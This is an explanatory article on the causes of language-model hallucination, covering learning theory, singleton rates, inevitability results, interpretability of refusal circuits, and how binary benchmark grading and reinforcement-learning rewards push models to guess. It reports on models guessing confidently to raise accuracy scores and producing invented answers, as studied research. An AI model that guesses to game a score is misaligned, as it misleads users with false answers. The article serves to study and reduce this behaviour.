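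Writing out reasoning often improves accuracy, so longer answers are not always a symptom of bias. In most of the models trained with reinforcement learning in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), length and accuracy rose together. But when training became unstable, some models repeated themselves until they ran out of context, which raised their average answer length without improving their reasoning.

### What shorter answers cost

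Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 960 responses by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to AIME problems. Longer responses were less likely to be correct. This alone doesn't show that length causes errors, because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes. But among responses of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and more contradictions.

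Overthinking was clearest when the model reached the correct answer, kept going and ended with a wrong one. Stopping earlier would have helped in these cases, but it would have hurt in others, where the model first reached a wrong answer and later corrected it.

A token budget ends the response, or the reasoning, after a certain number of tokens, whether or not the model is looping. This limits how long a loop can run, but a response that is cut off before it reaches a conclusion has no answer. Some developers also offer a verbosity setting, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5. It changes the length of the visible answer, while a separate setting controls how much the model reasons beforehand, so low verbosity doesn't prevent overthinking.

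Developers can also train a model to be brief. Lee and colleagues tried a "brevity bonus", which gave correct answers extra reward for being short. The shortest correct answer to a question received the full bonus, and one twice as long received half. They compared this with ordinary GRPO, Dr. GRPO and their own method, DASH. The table shows the percentage solved in four sets of difficult maths problems.

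| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

The brevity bonus made almost no difference to average accuracy, but compared with ordinary GRPO it lowered the score on AIME 2024 by 3.3 points and raised the score on MinervaMath by the same amount. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower AIME score to weaker self-correction, since the model trained with the bonus was less likely to recover from a wrong intermediate answer.

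Dr. GRPO was more accurate than ordinary GRPO on average, so removing the bias towards long wrong answers did not reduce overall accuracy. However, nearly all of Dr. GRPO's advantage came from AIME 2025.

DASH rewards and penalizes parts of a response instead of its total length. It splits the response into segments wherever the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 12". Segments that end in a correct answer are rewarded, and those that end in a wrong one are penalized. If the model confirms the same correct answer several times, the reward shrinks each time. When the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, training can therefore encourage the first part of the response and discourage the second, whereas ordinary GRPO penalizes both.

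DASH gave the highest average accuracy when combined with Dr. GRPO, and Lee and colleagues describe the resulting reasoning as longer but more productive. In correct responses, models trained with DASH found and resolved about twice as many contradictions as those trained with GRPO (0.92 per response against 0.47), and abandoned fewer approaches without good reason.

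## Why pretraining produces plausible falsehoods

Unlike a loop, a plausible falsehood can't be spotted from the text alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew, but the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later grading rewards guessing because it usually gives no credit for "I don't know".

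False statements in the training text cause some errors, since likelihood training rewards a model for reproducing them. True text can also lead to false output, though the reason is less obvious. A model trained only on true text could avoid errors by reciting its training documents or by answering everything with "I don't know", but it would then fail to capture the overall distribution of text, which is the aim of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to capture this distribution from a limited amount of text will write certain kinds of falsehood.

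### From writing to classifying

Each plausible text of a given kind, such as a sentence that gives someone's birthday, belongs either to a set V of valid texts or to a set E of errors. The training text contains only texts from V. The model gives each text x a probability q(x). Its error rate is the total probability it gives to E, which is the share of its samples that are false.

Kalai and colleagues then set up a quiz that asks whether a given text is valid. Half the texts are valid, in the same proportions as in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to answer the quiz without further training. A text x is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability q(x) greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

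A model that rarely writes errors has to concentrate its probability on valid texts, which also helps it in the quiz, so poor quiz results are a sign that the model writes errors. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the quiz, so it misclassifies 50% of the quiz. When the model writes a date itself, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

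### Theorem 1

The general result, Theorem 1 in the paper, is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are far more wrong outputs than right ones. The calibration gap δ is the absolute difference between the share of the model's samples that score above the threshold and the share of training texts that do. If these shares are 60% and 61%, δ is 0.01.

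The unseen birthday has one valid date, and δ is zero because no date scores above the threshold. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

Now suppose a model knows the birthdays of a fifth of the people in a set of questions and nothing about the rest. It classifies dates perfectly for the people it knows and is wrong half the time for the others, so its misclassification rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If "I don't know" is also a valid answer, each question has two valid answers and 364 errors. With δ = 0.01,

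error rate ≥ 2 × 0.4 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.78

At least 78% of the model's answers are then false, which is close to the 80% of people it knows nothing about.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold of 1/|E| separately. The model mislabels every error above the threshold as valid. Each of these errors appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. So above the threshold, the model's error rate is at least twice its misclassification rate.

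Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model labels as errors. Training text makes up half the quiz, so the share of it below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The model's own samples fall below the threshold at nearly the same rate as training text, with a difference of δ. At most |V| of the texts there are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for very little of the model's probability below the threshold, at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

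### Why the calibration gap is small

The theorem holds for every model, but it guarantees little when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. Suppose 70% of training texts score above the threshold but only 60% of the model's samples do. Multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by the same factor, slightly greater than one, and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would reduce the cross-entropy loss. At a factor of one, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to the factor has size δ. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, the slope is zero at the lowest loss, so δ is zero too.

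This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gives every text the same probability achieves it. Measurements on real models fit the argument. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found the same difference between base models and models with preference training.

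The proof uses only the probability of the finished text, not the order in which the tokens are produced, so it applies equally to a model that writes backwards or fills in masks. The preprint notes that people also produce words one at a time, and argues that this matters no more, statistically, in a language model than in a person.

### Facts that appear once

To turn the theorem into a prediction, we need to know how often a model will face questions about facts it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala estimate this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by counting the examples that appear exactly once, a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

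Suppose a training text mentions birthdays ten times. Four mentions are of Einstein's, three are of a film star's, and three other people's birthdays appear once each. Three of the ten mentions are singletons, so Turing's estimate is that about 30% of future mentions will concern someone new. This is because if we remove one of the ten mentions at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine contain nothing about that person. The nine represent the training text, and the removed mention represents the next question.

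Kalai and colleagues use this in a simplified setting where each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate s is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The table shows the result for birthdays when the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero.

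| Training examples (N) | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. As the table shows, this is approximately true for very large training sets. The bound also can't be much higher in this setting, because a fast, perfectly calibrated algorithm almost always has an error rate of at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

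A model's errors concern people whose birthdays were not in its training data, and the number of singletons indicates how common such people are. The errors needn't fall on the singletons themselves, since a model may reproduce a birthday that appeared only once, in an obituary for example. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries wrong because these appear so often.

Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The theorem already allows for them and leaves them out of the singleton count. If the training text includes a date for half the people it discusses and "I don't know" for the others, the model learns in pretraining to give dates about half the time, including for people who don't appear in the text.

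### Patterns and poor models

Many facts follow rules that a model can learn from other examples. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* calls these systematic facts and finds no statistical reason for models to get them wrong. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the example that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. A model can work this out without having seen the two numbers together, but no rule determines that Stephen King's *The Shining* came out in 1977.

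Spelling follows rules of this kind. A model that has read a lot of English can easily tell that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error, so it does well on the quiz and rarely writes such sentences. Hallucinations are usually fluent because spelling, grammar and politeness recur throughout the training text, whereas a particular date may not appear at all.

A model can also fail to learn a rule because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, instead of 1. Language models read tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the individual letters, so the model got the count wrong even though the word was in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

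Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, show more precisely how this happens. They predict each word from the previous two. Suppose a trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases, it predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If it gives "her" a probability of r and "his" the rest, it is wrong with probability 1 − r about the woman and r about the man, which averages to one half whatever r is. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that also used the beginning of the sentence would solve the problem.

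References to books and articles are a harder case for the theory. Researchers publicize their work on web pages and in CVs, and other people cite it in bibliographies, so few references should be singletons. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so this doesn't contradict it, but the singleton rate can be a poor guide to the actual error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

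*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists further causes. Some questions, such as how to decrypt a coded message, may require too much computation. Others differ from anything in the training text. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer as if the weights differed, as they do in more familiar questions.

### Tests of the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.) They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false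 combinations in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

The increase is in the predicted direction but only half as large as the rule of thumb suggests. It can still fit the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and the models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality. Some of the errors may also have come from using a bigram model, which picks the year based on the genre alone.

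They then fine-tuned four transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates ranging from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again made fewer false statements and also learned faster.

Miao and Kearns tested the role of calibration by making it worse. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, so that the model became overconfident about those facts and wrote them more often. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving with normal training. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to today's chatbots, late repetition increased the hallucination rate, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

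These experiments support the theory's account of which factors matter, but they used artificial data and models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also tested fine-tuning, not pretraining from scratch, so they can't show how well the singleton rate predicts the errors of a large base model. The review also seems not to have been fully independent, since the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which matches the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

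Uzunoglu and colleagues studied other effects of singletons. The earlier theory assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of discovering anything. In science, however, some are more plausible than others. If a model proposes only hypotheses with a 50% chance of being true, it makes on average one discovery for every falsehood, and with a 10% chance, it makes one for every nine falsehoods.

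In one study, researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then compared the proposals with results that came out after the models were trained. More singletons (items that appear only once) in the fine-tuning data consistently led to more correct proposals. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The study measured discoveries, not hallucinations, but it suggests that removing singletons to prevent falsehoods could also make a model less inventive.

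### Is hallucination inevitable?

Other researchers have made a stronger claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base their proof on Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models of a certain class, at every stage of training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

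| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

Every model gets at least one question wrong. For open-ended questions, Xu and colleagues can choose each correct answer to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

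The proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers. It shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not how often a model errs in the real one. Even infinitely many failures may hardly matter, because they could all be on questions nobody asks, such as those longer than a billion words. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources such as a search engine.

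Researchers also study "generation in the limit", a problem that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all valid statements. The generator is given a list of candidate languages but isn't told which one is the true language. An opponent reveals strings from the true language one at a time, and after each one the generator must produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, all the strings it produces belong to the true language.

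*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning every list whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because identifying the true language from the same examples is possible only for very limited lists. However, the generator may succeed only by producing a tiny part of the language, a failure that researchers call mode collapse.

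For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. A generator that outputs only numbers larger than any in its examples makes no more mistakes once the examples include a number larger than the excluded one, but it never produces the smaller numbers missing from the examples. A generator that can output any number not yet in the examples could produce those too, but any of them could be the excluded one, and no finite number of examples can rule this out.

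Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this conflict is general. For most lists of candidates, no generator that writes token by token can eventually produce only valid strings and still be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. The proof applies to any generator for which one can determine whether a given string is among its possible outputs. Token-by-token generators always meet this condition, but the limit doesn't come from writing token by token.

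Both requirements are stricter than most users need. A generator fails if it can produce even one invalid string, however improbable, and softmax gives every string some probability. Breadth requires it to be able to produce every valid string. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes a less demanding standard. If the valid strings are listed in some order, for example by importance, a generator can eventually avoid all errors while covering at least half of the list. It can't guarantee more, because the opponent can always reveal about half the strings first. But the generator may leave large gaps in the list, which in practice could be neglected topics or styles.

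*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, a fixed share of outputs, say 10%, must always be wrong. These collections are all uncountable, since error-free generation is eventually possible for every countable one. They therefore include languages that no computer program could define, so the result is less relevant to practice.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list if it also sees invalid strings, labelled as such. They suggest that post-training, in which models receive feedback on bad answers, may reduce hallucination for this reason.

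*Why Language Models Hallucinate* responds to the claims of inevitability by arguing that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This doesn't refute the inevitability theorems. They rule out a model that is both error-free and complete, and this system is incomplete because it neither answers every question nor produces every valid statement. Kalavasis and colleagues make the same point with a model that only ever writes "I am a language model".

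Theorem 1 permits this as well, because a model that abstains so often is badly calibrated. Consider a model that always says "I don't know" about birthdays, although only 5% of the replies in its training text do. All its samples score above the threshold, compared with 5% of training texts, so δ is 0.95. It labels every true date an error, which gives a misclassification rate of 0.475. The lower bound on the error rate is then 2 × 0.475 − 2/364 − 0.95, which is negative, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

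Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied models that give some probability to statements outside their training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and true ones are rare, such a model hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't prevent this. Arithmetic has rules that make some unseen sums more likely to be true than others, so a calculator can safely produce sums it has never seen. Birthdays have no such rules, so a model without outside sources can avoid errors about them only by repeating what it has read or by abstaining.

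Kalai and colleagues accept that a good assistant should therefore be poorly calibrated in the sense of Theorem 1. But a model that says "I don't know" about unseen birthdays more often than its training text does has a higher cross-entropy loss. So pretraining discourages the abstentions that would prevent these errors, and developers must later teach the model to abstain.

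## Why trained assistants still guess

Post-training should teach a model to abstain, and it partly does. Current assistants decline many questions for which a base model would make up an answer, but they still make up some answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an "I don't know" or a request for more context. One body with those initials is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

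Part of the explanation lies in how a model decides whether to answer at all, and part in the way developers score its answers.

### Familiar names, unknown facts

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues looked for this decision inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activations into many components called features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Some features were active when the prompt named a basketball player, film, city or song the model knew about, and others were active when it named one the model didn't know. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat version of the model refuse questions about entities it knew, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about entities it didn't know.

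Ferrando and colleagues found these features using autoencoders trained on the base model, so pretraining had already produced an internal signal of familiarity. Post-training seems to have repurposed that signal to control whether the model refuses.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, found a similar switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognizes the name in the question, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, because the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

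The switch can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to turn off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Once the model starts an answer, it also tends to stay consistent with it, which is the snowballing described earlier.

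If this account is right, models should invent answers most often about people and things they know only a little about. Complete ignorance is easier to handle. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, but one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

The evidence comes from a few models, all small by current standards, and Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The circuit also doesn't explain why training makes refusals as easy to turn off as it does. A developer could make them harder to turn off, but the model would then refuse some questions it would have answered correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the developer scores the result.

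### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including abstaining. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model always has such a guess available, whatever its beliefs are. There are finitely many plausible answers and one of them would earn the point, so at least one must have some chance of being right.

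A model that guesses on a thousand questions about strangers' birthdays gets about three right and 997 wrong, but its accuracy is still higher than that of a model that always answers "I don't know."

The advantage is only 0.3 percentage points for birthdays, but it is larger when the model can narrow down the answer. Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions without further instructions, then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and to guess if unsure.

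| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instructions | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, so its earlier, lower score had come from its caution. About 62% of its responses changed from no answer to an answer, and only about one in eleven of these new answers was right. They raised its accuracy by almost six points, though a user would hardly want them.

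Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so even on WildBench, admitting ignorance can score lower than a partly wrong answer. In SWE-bench, a programming test, a wrong repair gets the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find one. Automated graders also sometimes mark long, wrong solutions to maths problems as correct.

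Kalai and colleagues argue that these scores shape the models, because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. A technique that prevents hallucinations but lowers accuracy makes a model look worse. They think adding a few hallucination tests won't change that as long as the main tests reward guessing.

The argument explains a pressure on developers, who can resist it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on this test.

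### When a guess is worth the risk

The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors, as some school examinations do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect

p · 1 − (1 − p) · L

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, only if p is greater than L(1 − p), which rearranges to

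p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Where the score is negative, the model should abstain.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence needed | 40% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
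| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is hard to choose because some errors do more harm than others. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, whereas an overestimate of how many people an elevator can carry may be dangerous. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify L. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, which sets L to 1 for every question. If a test's penalty doesn't match the real harm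 from errors, the test favours models that guess too often or decline to answer too often.

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for errors in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. They call this an open rubric. In a closed rubric, the usual kind, the grader may penalize errors, but the question doesn't include the size of the penalty.

### A check that lowered accuracy

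To show how the rubric changes the incentives, Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

The method relies on invented answers varying more than remembered ones. If a model gets a question right in half its attempts and gives a different wrong answer each time, then without the check it is right 50% of the time and wrong the other 50%. With the check, both attempts are right 25% of the time, and the software abstains the other 75% because the attempts disagree. The check removes every error in this example, but also half of the correct answers. It doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes in both attempts.

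In February 2026, the researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, first with a closed rubric. They published each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
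| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

They then repeated the test with open rubrics. The next table shows the average score without and with the check.

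| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Now the check helped every model, both with no penalty and at penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so for the "no penalty" columns the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain in those columns comes from having two attempts to choose from and doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers plain accuracy.

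Some of the benefit came from the instructions alone. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the instructions didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when they did, slightly more than the 0.21 it scored with the check but no mention of the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for its best guess. So these models could already trade caution against accuracy to some extent, but the usual form of the test gave them no reason to.

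That ability was limited. In nearly every case the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical weakness. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model might learn to follow the stated penalty in a test and go on guessing in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues also use only three categories, right, wrong and no answer, which leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1977" that people would often want.

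### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

The same scoring does more direct damage when developers use it as the reward in training. In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of the model's other attempts at the same question. Suppose ten attempts at a hard question contain one right answer, four admissions of ignorance and five wrong answers. The table shows the advantages when a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and when wrong answers score -1 instead.

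| Attempts | Advantage, reward of 1 or 0 | Advantage, penalty of 1 for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right answer | +3.00 | +2.11 |
| 4 admissions of ignorance | −0.33 | +0.60 |
| 5 wrong answers | −0.33 | −0.90 |

With the plain reward, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, and strongly encourages the one lucky guess. If none of the ten responses is correct, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, not even to abstain when it can't answer. With the penalty, "I don't know" becomes more likely, while the six attempts to answer have a negative advantage on average.

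Song, Shi and Zhao measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They altered maths problems so that they had no answer, for example by removing necessary information. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce a model's refusals of such problems by more than 80%. Making these problems 10% of the training data, and rewarding the model for declining them, restored much of the lost behaviour with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. That is encouraging, although a missing number in a maths problem is easier to recognize than a gap in the model's own knowledge.

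*TruthRL* (2025) used three levels of reward, for right answers, abstentions and errors, and found fewer hallucinations than with the usual two. But a fixed penalty for errors teaches the model a single confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, when the threshold should be higher for medical questions and lower for a pub quiz.

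Another approach trains the model to say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. The reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of forecasts. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model claims 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.09. If it states 40%, it earns 0.64 or −0.16, an average of 0.16. Honesty always gives the highest average, which works out at p² for an answer with probability p of being right. Because p² grows with p, the model also still gains by finding better answers.

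In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. A user or program can then choose a confidence threshold, for instance by hiding every answer with confidence below 75%.

Stating low confidence in an answer is different from abstaining, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only false answers, assign each a confidence of 0%, and be perfectly calibrated. The reward above guards against this because such a model would earn nothing, but a calibration score alone does not. Some readers also ignore warnings of low confidence, so for them it may be better to withhold the answer.

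### How often current models guess

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a widely reported benchmark that measures guessing. It contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from public policy to Python libraries. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, adds one point for each right answer and applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as

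wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 50%, although only 10 of its 90 answers are wrong. A model that gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 makes the same number of errors, but its rate is 20%.

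*AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. Only three leading models scored above zero on the index.

A year later, accuracy is much higher, but some leading models still guess about half the time when they don't know the answer. The next table uses the October results from an updated version of the test, published in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate values calculated from the published figures.

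| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than either Gemini model, but also many more wrong ones. By these figures, Opus is better than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about 60% as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 44 and Opus about 13.

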